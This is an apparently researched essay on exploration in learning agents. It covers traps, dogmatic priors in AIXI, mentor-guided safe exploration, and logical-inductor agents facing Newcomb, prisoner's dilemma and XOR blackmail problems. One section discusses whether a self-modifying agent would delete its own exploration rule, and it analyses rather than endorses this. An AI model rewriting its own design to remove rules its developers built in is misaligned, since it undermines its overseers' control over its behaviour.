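"Incapacitated" covers a wide range of outcomes. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an event can become inaccessible for obscure reasons that involve no real loss of capacity. Catt (2022) overstates the result in the thesis *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* by saying that the agent will essentially die.

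Cohen also presented the paper in a forum post, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. A reader objected that the theorem concerns an agent prepared for any possible universe, including one where the laws of physics change tomorrow. The reader argued that people know this won't happen, so they can do well with far less exploration. Cohen replied that people are only "pretty sure" of it, and that under more realistic kinds of uncertainty an agent must still choose between giving up knowledge and risking destruction.

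The objection does limit what the theorem shows. A sensible agent would consider the environment in the proof, which turns into paradise at the eighth press, extremely unlikely. An agent that weighed the tiny chance of paradise against the 1 per cent risk of destruction would not press the button. It would lose its guarantee of eventually doing well in every computable environment, but no one has shown that a real agent needs that guarantee. Cohen's reply is stronger for risks that sensible people disagree about, such as a new line of scientific research with an unknown chance of disaster.

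### What an agent can lose by never exploring

In a comment on *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Wei Dai asked why the paper didn't simply conclude that we should use Bayesian optimality instead. A Bayes-optimal agent starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each environment it considers possible, and chooses the policy with the highest expected total reward. It explores only when it expects exploring to increase that reward. Cohen answered that almost every policy is Bayes-optimal under some prior, so the advice rules out few policies until someone has chosen the prior.

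Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, give a severe example of this problem for AIXI, the theoretical agent that considers every computable environment. They choose an arbitrary computable policy and construct a "hell" environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. A dogmatic prior gives this environment much more weight (for example, 100 times as much) than the ordinary mixture of all computable environments.

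While the agent follows the policy, both components predict the same observations, so its observations cannot change the ratio of 100 to 1. Deviating has value 0 if the hell environment is real and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is at most 1/101, or about 0.0099. The agent therefore keeps following the policy as long as the policy's expected value is above 0.01. It might receive a reward of 0.02 per round forever when another action would have given 1.

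Garrabrant's rich trader maintains a false price in much the same way. But AIXI does not run into division by zero. Its estimate for the untaken action is wrong even though it is well defined at every step.

Leike and Hutter note that an extra exploration component can alleviate the problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws an environment from its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were the true one, and then draws again. With the weights above, about one draw in 101 comes from the ordinary mixture, and the agent may then deviate and find that no hell follows.

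Thompson sampling is weakly asymptotically optimal, and Cohen and colleagues point out that it tries everything whether or not there is a heaven. If the hell environment were real, Thompson sampling would eventually lead the agent into it. A prior that looks far too cautious in a safe world would be prudent in a dangerous one, and in Leike and Hutter's construction the agent can learn which world it is in only by deviating.

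### Weighing information against its cost

Appel thinks an agent should explore only if it believes that the action isn't a trap and that the information will be worth more than the temporary loss. Suppose an agent has 100 rounds left and a safe action that pays 1 per round. An untried action has a 2 per cent chance of paying 2 every round and a 1 per cent chance of ending all reward. Otherwise it pays nothing, and the agent can go back to the safe action. Trying it once is worth

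0.02×200 + 0.97×99 + 0.01×0 = 100.03,

slightly more than the 100 the agent would get by playing safe. If the chance of a trap were 2 per cent instead of 1, the trial would be worth only 99.04 and the agent should leave the action alone. An ε-exploration rule would force the trial at the same rate in both cases.

The calculation quickly becomes harder when there are many actions and each result affects which trials are worth making next. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, explains that the Bayes-optimal policy balances reward and information automatically, but most planning methods only approximate it because of the computation involved. *Model-Based Bayesian Exploration* (2013) uses a simpler test. It estimates how much the agent would gain by learning an action's true value exactly, which is an upper limit on the short-term value of one trial. By trying that action, the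 agent expects to lose the difference between the best action's expected value and that of the action it tries. Once the agent is confident of its estimates, the possible gain is close to zero and it stops exploring.

An agent can reason correctly and still be mistaken to stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always pays 0.5. Another pays 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is an even chance that the step never comes. The agent multiplies rewards by 0.9 for each step of delay. At the start, the second action has a 25 per cent chance of paying already, so one trial is worth 0.25 + 0.75×0.9×0.5 = 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never pay rises to 102/103. Another trial is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent never makes one. If payments begin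 at step 500, the agent keeps earning 0.5 when it could earn 1. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for an agent to stop exploring, given the consequences of exploring forever.

How often an agent faces such a choice depends on how much it can learn without trying the dangerous action. Appel expects that evidence from elsewhere will correct most false fears. For example, small nuclear tests reveal much about a full arsenal, and a physical law that applied to only one action would be complicated enough to deserve a low prior probability. Kosoy replied that some simple hypotheses predict accurately until a critical decision and then make manipulative predictions, so earlier evidence can't rule them out.

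Kosoy also argued that whether something counts as a trap depends on how one divides uncertainty into hypotheses. Suppose action A leads to heaven with probability 70 per cent and to hell otherwise, while B gives even odds. If this is a single environment with random outcomes, A is the best choice and there is nothing to learn. Suppose instead that each action's result is fixed but unknown. If the two results are independent, there is a 15 per cent chance that A leads to hell and B to heaven, in which case an agent that chooses A has made an irreparable mistake.

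| | One environment with chance | Several environments without chance |
|---|---|---|
| Best action given the agent's beliefs | A | A |
| Chance of heaven | 70% | 70% |
| Chance of heaven for someone who knew the true environment | 70% | 85% |
| Average shortfall | 0 | 15 percentage points |

The agent has the same probabilities and makes the same choice in both columns, and only the comparison with someone better informed changes. Kosoy's more realistic case involves quantum events, which look random to an agent that knows only quantum theory. If a deeper theory could predict them, a strategy that was optimal for this agent could look suicidal to one that knew the deeper theory. Kosoy concludes that we can't realistically promise an agent that handles all traps successfully, but we can aim for one that is optimal given our own beliefs.

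### Leaving the risky trials to a mentor

A mentor who already knows which actions are dangerous can supply information that would be too risky for the agent to collect itself. In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent may hand any decision to an advisor, who acts in its place while it watches. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses about how the environment works and what the advisor would do. It regularly draws one at random and follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. It takes an action itself only if the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list, and otherwise it delegates.

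In the example with actions a and b, the advisor takes only the action that isn't the trap. The agent doesn't know which one that is, so neither action passes the check and it delegates to the advisor. When it sees the advisor take a, it rules out the hypothesis that a is the trap and can take a by itself from then on.

Kosoy's advisor must never enter a trap and, in every state, must have at least some fixed chance of taking the best action. It needn't be skilled, and where there are no traps, even an advisor that acts at random qualifies. The agent can learn to do much better than such an advisor. If the agent's planning horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, Kosoy's bound on total regret grows about 1,000-fold and the bound on delegations about tenfold. The proof covers only finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses, and one of the hypotheses must be true. Someone also has to set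 the algorithm's parameters in advance for a particular horizon.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee for the much larger class of all computable environments. Mentee has beliefs about the environment and the mentor's policy, and is more likely to defer to the mentor when it expects to learn more from watching. Its prior leaves only a finite amount of information to gain, so the probability of deferring tends to zero. In the limit, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor in expected reward. This result assumes that the mentor's real policy is among those Mentee considers and that Mentee's planning horizon stays bounded.

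Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor's behaviour, but Cohen and colleagues say that poor generalisation could lead to its destruction when it acts on its own estimates. Their guarantee also compares Mentee's performance with what the mentor would achieve from the same position, so Mentee could fall into a trap and still satisfy it.

The test of Mentee used a ten-by-ten grid with walls, reward dispensers and traps in which an agent lost 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, including Thompson sampling. Those three agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to its mentor in about 7 per cent of steps. The test shows that the mechanism can work when the mentor knows every trap in advance.

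A more demanding standard limits the total risk of catastrophe. An agent that takes a 1 per cent risk in 1,000 of a million rounds has an average risk of one in 100,000 per round, but its chance of surviving them all is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) therefore multiplies the agent's chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round and compares the product with the mentor's.

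They assume that using the mentor's action from one situation in another adds a risk at most proportional to the distance between the two. Even with this assumption, in the worst case any agent must either keep asking for help at a constant rate or face near-certain catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy also belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting without catastrophes, their algorithm brings both the total extra risk and the rate of asking to zero as the number of rounds grows.

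*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that must also earn high rewards, with infinitely many possible states and no resets. The agent's average regret relative to the mentor and its rate of asking for help both tend to zero, though perhaps very slowly. If describing a situation takes n numbers, the bound on total regret over T rounds grows roughly as T to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2). With ten numbers, halving the bound on average regret would take about four million times as many rounds.

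All of these results depend on a mentor whose actions are safe enough to copy. Letting a mentor veto dangerous actions would interfere less with the agent, but Cohen and colleagues doubt that people could always recognise the danger. A mentor who would never carry out some complicated and disastrous series of actions might still see nothing wrong when the agent proposes it. Copying also limits what the agent learns. Kosoy's agent never tries an action that its advisor would certainly avoid, so it never tests its estimate for that action.

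### Whether an agent would remove its own exploration rule

An agent that can rewrite its own code has a reason to delete its exploration rule if it expects exploring to leave it worse off. Appel expects any such agent to do this as it matures, because of the potential for catastrophe. At any given time, AIXI expects to do better by following its usual policy than by adding forced exploration to it. The same is true of an agent that already has correct estimates for the two bills, since exploring costs it money and gives it no new information.

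Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, replied that the agent would keep the rule if it could recognise that the rule was useful. His main example is the chicken rule, under which a proof-based agent takes any action it can prove it won't take. Without this rule, Demski says, it is unclear how the agent could decide anything. The agent could see that deleting the rule would leave it unable to reason about the consequences of its other options.

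The same considerations seemed to Demski to apply to exploration, but he warned that the analogy might not hold once it was better understood. One reason is that Löb's theorem shapes most of what researchers know about whether proof-based agents would preserve their own design, but the theorem doesn't carry over when "provable" is replaced with "has a probability of at least 95 per cent".

Exploration is also riskier than the chicken rule. A sound agent never has to act on the chicken rule, but exploration requires real trials, and one of those may be a trap. Demski's reply shows that an agent could have a good reason to keep an exploration rule, but it would still have to weigh that reason against the risk.

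It would also have to weigh them using its current estimates, which may themselves need correcting. An agent with a dogmatic prior values any deviation at no more than 0.0099, so it would see forced deviations as almost pure loss. The more firmly it holds its false belief, the more reason it would seem to have to delete the rule that could correct that belief. An agent that had committed to the rule before forming such beliefs would avoid this problem, but it would still be exposed to any real trap the rule made it try.

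## Acting at random and acting by choice: what the explored outcomes measure

An agent that retains its exploration rule in an environment without traps keeps collecting results for every action. Those results come from rounds in which the rule forced the action, but the agent uses them to decide whether to take the action by choice. The same action can have different results when it is forced and when it is chosen. Garrabrant points out that a forced action may take a different amount of computing time and, more importantly, may be harder for others to predict. He considers this difference a bigger problem with exploration than the harm from taking bad actions.

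A conditional expectation mixes results of both kinds. For an action a,

E[U | A=a] = w·E[U | A=a, explored] + (1−w)·E[U | A=a, chosen]

where w is the probability that exploration forced the action, given that the agent took it. If the rule forces a in a fraction e of all rounds and the agent chooses it in a fraction c, then w = e/(e+c).

If ε is 0.02 in the two-bill example and the agent takes the ten whenever it doesn't explore, the rule forces each bill in 1 per cent of rounds and the agent chooses the ten in the other 98 per cent. The weight on exploration is then 0.01/0.99, or about 0.01, for the ten and exactly 1 for the five, as it is for any action the agent never chooses. The agent therefore compares what happens when it chooses the ten with what happens when the rule forces it to take the five. Lowering ε doesn't help, because the weight for the five stays at 1.

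This does no harm with the bills, because a five-dollar bill is worth five dollars whether the agent takes it at random or by choice. It matters when someone else's behaviour depends on what the agent is likely to do.

### A predictor that knows only what the agent knows

The name LIEDT, short for logical-inductor evidential decision theory, refers to the agent that explores when the sentence S_n is true and otherwise takes the action with the highest conditional expectation. Demski's version of Newcomb's problem gives this agent a predictor that consults the agent's own market:

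U_n = 10·P_n(A_n=one-box) − 1(A_n=one-box)

The first term is the expected value of the opaque box, which the predictor fills with a prize worth 10 as often as the market expects one-boxing. The second term is the prize worth 1 that the agent gives up by leaving the transparent box.

LIEDT learns to take both boxes. A logical inductor learns to predict its own prices, so its error about p, the market's probability of one-boxing, tends to zero. Conditioning on an action can magnify that error, but only by a limited factor, because exploration keeps the probability of each action near or above 0.01. The market's estimate for one-boxing therefore approaches 10p − 1 and its estimate for two-boxing approaches 10p. The estimate for two-boxing is eventually higher by about 1 whatever p is, so from some point on the agent two-boxes whenever it doesn't explore.

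The table compares this outcome with that of an agent that explores at the same rate but otherwise always takes one box.

| | Chooses one box | Chooses two boxes (LIEDT) |
|---|---|---|
| Market's probability of one-boxing | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Utility in one-box rounds | 8.9 (mostly chosen) | −0.9 (all forced) |
| Utility in two-box rounds | 9.9 (all forced) | 0.1 (mostly chosen) |
| Average utility | 8.91 | 0.09 |

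LIEDT compares the two utilities within a column, and in both columns two-boxing yields 1 more than one-boxing. It doesn't compare the 8.9 from choosing one box with the 0.1 from choosing two, because those figures are in different columns. If LIEDT started out one-boxing, its forced trials of two-boxing would yield 9.9, so it would begin to choose two boxes. As the market adjusted, p would fall. The agent's utility would drop from 8.9 to 0.1, even though its trials would show two-boxing yielding 1 more at every stage.

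Garrabrant gives a variant with the two bills, in which the agent gets a small reward for taking the ten and a much larger one if the market predicts that it will take the five. The agent learns to take the ten. Garrabrant explains that the prediction is a number the agent can look up, and that it stays the same whichever bill exploration makes the agent take, because the market can't predict when the agent will explore.

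This is consistent with the usual calculation for Newcomb's problem, in which an evidential agent facing a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time takes one box. That calculation assumes that the agent's action is still evidence about the prediction after the agent has considered everything else it knows. LIEDT already knows the prediction, so its action adds no evidence. The predictor in the right-hand column is also very accurate, since it gives two-boxing a probability of 0.99 and the agent two-boxes 99 per cent of the time, but it can't identify the occasions when the agent will one-box.

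A predictor that can pick them out changes the result. If it always knows the actual action, the utility becomes

U_n = 10·1(A_n=one-box) − 1(A_n=one-box) = 9·1(A_n=one-box).

A forced trial of one-boxing now yields 9 and a forced trial of two-boxing yields nothing. LIEDT learns to take one box and earns 8.91 on average. The more powerful logical inductor that Garrabrant describes is a predictor of this kind.

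LIEDT can take one box even when the predictor is imperfect. Suppose the predictor foresees the actual action in a fraction s of rounds and otherwise relies on the market's price, and the agent can't tell these rounds apart. One-boxing then has an advantage of 10s − 1, so LIEDT takes one box if s is greater than 1/10. The advantage depends on how often the predictor foresees the action in forced trials, however rare those trials are.

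### An opponent that imitates the agent

An imitator in the prisoner's dilemma creates the same difficulty. The payoffs are again 2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects. Suppose the opponent is about as powerful as the agent and tries to copy it by cooperating with probability q, the market's probability that the agent will cooperate. The agent's expected payoff is then 2q if it cooperates and 3q + (1−q), or 2q + 1, if it defects.

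With ε at 0.02, an agent that starts out cooperating has a q of 0.99. It gets 1.98 on average when it cooperates and 2.98 when exploration makes it defect, so it learns to defect. The opponent learns to expect this, and q falls to 0.01. The agent's average reward drops from 1.99 to 1.01 per round. According to Garrabrant, the agent continues to treat the opponent's growing distrust as independent of its own action.

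Before the agent changed its behaviour, the two players made the same move in about 98 per cent of rounds. In an earlier example, an evidential agent cooperated with an opponent that matched its move only 90 per cent of the time. That opponent was equally likely to match either move, so it was likely to defect when the agent did. The imitator nearly always matches the agent because both nearly always cooperate, and it cooperates just as often when the agent defects. LIEDT therefore gets the same figures as the causal reasoner, 2q and 2q + 1, although it uses the evidential rule.

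An exact copy is a safer partner for LIEDT than an imitator. LIEDT uses the market's prices, not a coin toss, to decide when to explore, so a copy that runs the same program on the same prices explores in the same rounds and makes the same forced moves. When the agent is forced to defect, its copy defects too and the agent receives a payoff of 1, so it learns to cooperate. If each copy tossed its own coin to decide when to explore, the other copy would nearly always cooperate when one was forced to defect, and both would learn to defect.

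### Comparing forced actions with each other

LIEDT's comparison is lopsided, because it sets a mostly chosen action against a forced one. A second agent, LICDT (logical-inductor causal decision theory), removes the imbalance by using only exploration rounds. For each action it computes

E_n[U_n | A_n=a and S_n],

the expected utility given that the agent takes the action while exploring. In the weighted average, this amounts to setting w to 1 for every action. The intention was to judge an action by what it does when taken at random, and so to ignore the correlations that lead evidential agents to take one box or cooperate with their copies.

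When LIEDT settles on a single action, its estimates for the other actions come entirely from exploration, so they equal LICDT's. The two agents can disagree only about the value of the chosen action. Suppose the ten-dollar bill were worth 10 dollars to an agent that chose it and 4 dollars to one that took it because of a forced trial. LICDT would value the ten at 4 and take the five. LIEDT could also get stuck taking the five, but if it was already taking the ten, it would value the ten at about 9.94 and keep taking it.

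Such a problem pays the agent according to its reasons. Demski proposed a fairness condition to exclude it, with two requirements:

1. If two agents' probabilities for each action approach the same limits, the expected utility of each action also approaches the same limit for both agents.
2. These limits stay the same if one also conditions on exploration.

The second requirement fails in a puzzle where a troll destroys a bridge if the agent crosses it while exploring. Demski's Newcomb example meets both requirements. At any given p, one-boxing yields 10p − 1 whether the agent chose it or a rule forced it, so LIEDT's poor result doesn't depend on the environment treating exploration rounds differently. The trials correctly measure the result of a single departure from the agent's usual behaviour, but they can't measure what would happen if that usual behaviour were different, because p would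 then be different too.

Demski could prove agreement between LIEDT and LICDT only in an easy case, where utility depends on the action alone and no two actions have the same utility. Forced exploration eventually lets the market rank the utilities correctly, so both agents choose the best action whenever they aren't exploring.

In a broader class of fair problems, a small change in the action probabilities changes the expected utilities only slightly. If either agent's behaviour converges in such a problem, it converges to an equilibrium, a set of action probabilities that is a best response to the utilities it produces. The equilibria are the same for both agents, but the agents might settle on different ones or might not converge at all.

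Demski's conjecture covers a narrower class, where the payoff depends only on the action and on the probabilities that the agent's own market assigns to its actions. Demski conjectured that if one agent can converge to some equilibrium, there is a logical inductor with which the other converges to it too. Demski gave no proof and doubted that this fairness condition was in its best form, partly because it depends on which logical inductor the agent uses.

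### Whether a random trial is the right experiment

One defence of exploration treats it as a randomised experiment. In a drug trial, a coin toss decides who gets the drug, so the patients' health can't influence the decision and any difference in recovery must come from the drug. Similarly, if nothing in the agent's surroundings can predict a forced trial, what follows the trial must be an effect of the action. On this view, LIEDT is right to take both boxes when the predictor knows no more than LIEDT does, because the trials have shown that taking the second box adds 1 and leaves the prediction unchanged.

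This defence is harder to make when the predictor is perfect. The opaque box is then full in every trial where the agent is forced to take it alone, so an experimenter would conclude that one-boxing fills the box, even though, by the ordinary physical account, the predictor filled it earlier. Both LIEDT and LICDT act on the experimenter's conclusion and take one box. The causal order that an agent learns by exploring can therefore differ from the physical order, because anything that depends on an accurate prediction of the trials looks like an effect of them. This does the agent no harm here, but it means that LICDT does not follow causal decision theory as most philosophers understand it.

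*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* objects more generally to treating an action as an outside intervention. This makes sense if the agent is separate from the system it is predicting, but an agent inside the system that reasons this way ignores what its choice reveals about similar agents.

Critics of the experimental view say that exploration measures the wrong thing, because other people predict what the agent deliberately does. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, give an example with self-driving cars. Each day a car chooses at random whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which it chose, so they treat it the same either way. The trial would probably favour careful driving, because fewer accidents would outweigh longer journeys. If a manufacturer then put many careful cars on the road, other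 drivers would learn that these cars rarely take risks and would cut in front of them. Journeys would become much longer, and part of the gain in safety would disappear. Human drivers have reportedly bullied timid self-driving cars in this way.

The random trial in this example correctly measures how a day's driving style affects journeys when other drivers' expectations are fixed, but the manufacturer needs to know what happens when those expectations change. Randomising over days can't reveal that, however long the trial lasts. The manufacturer would have to drive carefully in one town long enough for local drivers to notice, and compare that town with another.

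The criticism applies only to the parts of the world that respond to the agent's policy. For everything else, a forced trial and a deliberate choice have the same result. Wet roads, for example, don't become more slippery because a car has a reputation for caution. Bell and colleagues expect most real situations to be only partly like Newcomb's problem.

A causal decision theorist could also reply that LIEDT isn't making a mistake, because the prediction is already fixed in each round and two-boxing pays 1 more. This is a good answer for an agent that makes a single choice. It is less convincing for an agent that uses the same rule every round with a predictor that knows it, because the rule then determines whether the agent earns 0.09 or 8.91.

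### Which policies a value-based learner can settle on

Bell and colleagues prove that the result for Newcomb's problem holds for a large family of learning algorithms. They study agents that keep a running estimate of the reward from each action and increasingly take the action with the highest estimate. The environment may respond to the agent's policy (the probabilities with which it takes each action) as well as to the action it takes. In their version of Newcomb's problem, if an agent one-boxes with probability p, the expected reward is 10p for taking one box and 10p + 5 for taking two. Its average reward is 5 + 5p, so it does best by always taking one box.

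Their main theorem concerns ratifiable policies. A policy is strongly ratifiable if every action it ever takes has the highest expected reward, given that the agent is following that policy. Suppose an agent's estimates become accurate for all actions, which normally requires trying each one infinitely often, and that in the limit it takes only the actions that look best. If its policy converges, it must converge to a strongly ratifiable one. Otherwise another action would eventually have a higher estimate, and the agent would switch to it. In Newcomb's problem, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to take both boxes every time, which earns 5 instead of 10.

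Reducing exploration over time doesn't avoid this result, because the theorem holds even if the exploration rate tends to zero, as long as the trials never stop. If they do stop, the agent's estimates need to be accurate only for the actions it continues to take, and the policy has to meet only a weaker condition, that all the actions it takes have the same expected reward. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition. An agent that has stopped testing the alternatives could therefore settle on one-boxing, which is the best policy available, but it could also settle on the five-dollar bill, which is a mistake. Continuing the trials forever would prevent the agent from settling on either.

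Sometimes the best policy fails even the weaker condition. In one example, an agent takes the first of two actions with probability x. The expected reward is 1 − 100(x − ½)² for the first action and −100(x − ½)² for the second. The first is always better by 1, but both become very bad when the agent is predictable. The best policy takes the first action with probability 0.505 and earns about 0.5 on average. A learner that keeps exploring and converges must end up taking the first action every time, which earns −24.

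Convergence isn't guaranteed either. In the Death in Damascus problem, an agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and it survives only if it avoids the city where Death has predicted it will be. Tossing a fair coin is both the best policy and the only strongly ratifiable one. An agent that takes the better-looking action except when it explores never mixes its actions equally, so if it explores forever, its policy never settles. Softmax agents, which give better-looking actions higher probabilities, can mix more smoothly, but Bell and colleagues construct a three-action problem in which some of these agents also never settle, because they tend to drift away from the only ratifiable mixture.

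Every problem in which rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy has at least one strongly ratifiable policy. Against a rock-paper-scissors opponent who knows the agent's policy, some value-based learners find the best strategy, which is to play each move a third of the time.

A problem may also have several ratifiable policies, some better than others. Suppose an agent plays a coordination game with someone who follows the same policy, and each receives 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing if they differ. Always choosing a, always choosing b, and choosing a one third of the time are all strongly ratifiable, with average rewards of 2, 1 and two thirds. If an agent has settled on b, its trials of a nearly always fail because its partner is still choosing b. LIEDT and LICDT might converge to different equilibria in this kind of problem.

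*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) uses the theorem as a reason to evaluate policies more directly, instead of only learning values for actions in a fixed environment. The paper describes an agent for small bandit and Newcomb-like problems that plans for the worst case, meaning the lowest expected reward consistent with its beliefs.

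### What random trials discard about the agent's inclinations

Randomisation can also hide information contained in the agent's own inclination. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, illustrate this with a casino that has two slot machines. A gambler's natural choice depends on whether the gambler is drunk and whether the machines' lights are blinking. Gamblers don't realise this, but the casino does, and it sets the machines to pay least when people follow their inclinations. The four combinations of these conditions are equally common.

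| Situation | Natural choice | First machine pays out | Second machine pays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, lights off | First | 10% | 50% |
| Sober, lights blinking | Second | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk, lights off | Second | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk, lights blinking | First | 20% | 40% |

Gamblers who follow their inclinations win 15 per cent of the time on either machine. The law requires a payout rate of at least 30 per cent, so inspectors pay randomly chosen gamblers to play randomly chosen machines. Each machine then pays out 30 per cent of the time and the casino passes. The machines look equally good in both sets of data, so an algorithm that learns only the average payout of each machine can do no better than choosing at random. But a gambler who always plays the machine she is not inclined to choose wins 45 per cent of the time.

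The randomised trial accurately measures each machine's average payout. But it averages over people who were about to choose the first machine and people who were about to choose the second, so it loses the gambler's one clue about her situation, which is the machine she was about to choose. Bareinboim and colleagues propose instead to compare E[Y_a | X=x] for each action a, where x is the action the agent is about to take and Y_a is the payout it would get by taking a. They estimate these quantities by interrupting the agent just before it acts, recording its intention, and randomising its action separately for each intention.

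They tested the idea with Thompson sampling. Over 1,000 plays, averaged over 1,000 runs, the standard algorithm won about 150 fewer times than a player who knew the true situation each time. An algorithm that also took the intention into account won about 11 fewer times, and the full causal version about 1 fewer. Most of the improvement therefore came from recording the intention. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the causal version takes the payouts for following one's inclination from observations of ordinary gamblers, so it has to play only to learn the payouts for going against that inclination.

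Observational and randomised data can also favour different machines. In a second set of payouts, people who naturally choose the first machine win 40 per cent of the time, and those who choose the second win 15 per cent. In a randomised trial, the second machine is slightly better, at 37.5 per cent against 35. Going against one's inclination again wins 45 per cent of the time. In this case, standard Thompson sampling lost about 84 wins per 1,000 plays, and the causal version lost about 5. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the method from single choices to sequences of decisions.

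A logical-inductor agent could use the same method, because it can work out its intended choice before the exploration rule overrides it. This would help if something the agent couldn't observe affected both its estimates and its payoffs, but it wouldn't make LIEDT one-box. If the agent was about to one-box and p was 0.99, one-boxing would pay 8.9 and two-boxing 9.9. If it was about to two-box and p was 0.01, one-boxing would pay −0.9 and two-boxing 0.1. Two-boxing pays 1 more in both groups. In the casino, the gambler's inclination is a symptom of her circumstances, so she can ignore it without changing them. But in Newcomb's problem, the predictor responds to the agent's settled inclination, and an agent that always overrode it would have a different settled inclination.

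### When the agent's own action is evidence

The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* treat their own actions as evidence about the world. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent, and the agent updates its beliefs after both actions and observations. To evaluate an action, it predicts what it would observe after learning that it had taken that action. This prediction depends on both the action's effect in each universe and the evidence the action gives about which universe the agent is in.

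In the paper's main example, two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. Neither knows that they are identical. Each begins with a probability α that the other is an exact copy and otherwise assumes that the other's policy is an independent draw from the same collection of deterministic policies. Let m be the probability that a policy drawn from that collection would have defected in every round so far. After a run of mutual defection, the probability that the other agent is a copy is

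α / (α + (1−α)m).

With the payoffs used here, cooperation becomes the better choice once this probability exceeds one half. Suppose α is 0.1 and m halves in each of the first few rounds. After three rounds of mutual defection, the probability of a copy is 0.47, and after four it is 0.64. Both agents therefore defect for four rounds and cooperate from the fifth onward. If α is too small, they defect forever, because some policies in the collection always defect, which keeps m from falling far enough.

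These agents reach cooperation without forced trials. For the conditional expectations to exist, the agent's beliefs must give every possible history a positive probability, a condition the paper calls a grain of uncertainty. A wide enough set of hypotheses guarantees this, such as one that includes a universe in which everything happens at random. In the limit, the agent may become certain of its own policy, which can make the expectations undefined again. The paper then defines them as limits of the expectations under beliefs that still give every action some probability, much as Selten did with players' mistakes.

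As with Selten's slips, this defines the expectations but doesn't make them correct, and these agents can be as dogmatic as AIXI about deviating from their policy. Treating actions as evidence can make the problem worse, because the agent may also believe that deviating would be a sign that it lives in a bad universe, even if the deviation itself did no damage. The paper proves that for any deterministic policy and environment, some set of beliefs makes the agent stick to that policy. It leaves how such agents should explore to future work.

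Adding ordinary exploration would endanger the cooperation in the example. If each agent explored independently with ε at 0.02, one of them would defect alone in about one round in fifty. A single such round would rule out the hypothesis that the two follow the same deterministic policy, and both would go back to defecting. The agents could instead consider the hypothesis that they are copies that explore at random. But once each was confident that both cooperated 99 per cent of the time and explored independently, its own defection would fit what it already believed and would give it no information about the other's action in that round. Defecting would then look better by 1, as it does to LIEDT when it faces an imitator.

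## Problems in which the outcome depends on whether the agent is exploring

When a perfect predictor fills the boxes in Newcomb's problem, forced trials make it look as if taking one box puts the money there, and an agent that acts on this does well. In other problems, the same kind of inference leads the agent to do very badly. This can happen when someone foresees the forced trials and uses that prediction to decide which situations the agent will face, or when someone treats an action differently because it is a trial.

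### Blackmail by a perfect predictor

In the problem known as XOR blackmail, a disaster that costs the agent 2 happens in 1 per cent of rounds, whatever the agent does. A blackmailer can foresee both the disaster and how the agent would respond to a letter demanding 1. The blackmailer sends the letter if exactly one of two things is true: the disaster happens, or the agent would pay. ("XOR" is short for "exclusive or", the logical term for this condition.)

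| | Disaster (1% of rounds) | No disaster (99% of rounds) | Average loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that always pays | No letter, loses 2 | Letter, loses 1 | 1.01 |
| Agent that always refuses | Letter, loses 2 | No letter, loses nothing | 0.02 |

Paying does not prevent the disaster, and an agent that pays loses about 50 times as much as one that refuses. LICDT, which judges actions only by their results in exploration rounds, nevertheless learns to pay. It treats the letter as an observation, so it consults only the exploration rounds in which a letter arrived. In those rounds, an agent forced to pay always loses 1, because it gets a letter only when there is no disaster, while an agent forced to refuse always loses 2, because it gets a letter only when there is one. Demski proves that the market learns both figures, after which LICDT pays whenever it has a choice.

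Both figures are correct, but they leave out the rounds without a letter. Suppose the rule would force the agent to refuse in 10,000 rounds. In about 9,900 of them there is no disaster, so no letter arrives and the agent loses nothing. LICDT's estimate for refusing comes entirely from the 100 rounds with a disaster, which cost 200 in total. If the rule would instead force the agent to pay in 10,000 rounds, about 9,900 letters arrive, and the total cost is 10,100. The agent would see this difference only if it judged a rule for answering letters before any letter arrived, as policy selection does.

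Philosophers usually expect causal decision theory to refuse, because paying has no effect on the disaster. LICDT was meant to be a causal agent, but in its experiments a refusal always comes with a disaster and a payment never does, so it pays. LIEDT pays for the same reason. According to Demski, both agents refuse if the blackmailer can predict them no better than they can predict themselves. The letter then gives no information linking the agent's actual response to the disaster, so paying costs 1 and brings no benefit.

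### When the agent is too sure of what it will do

Demski later noticed that these agents can refuse a perfect blackmailer after all, though for a bad reason, if they explore by consulting the market's predictions of their own actions. Under Garrabrant's exploration clauses, with two actions and a threshold of 0.01, an agent that is more than 99 per cent sure it will take one action takes the other. The relevant probability here is the one the market gives once the letter has arrived.

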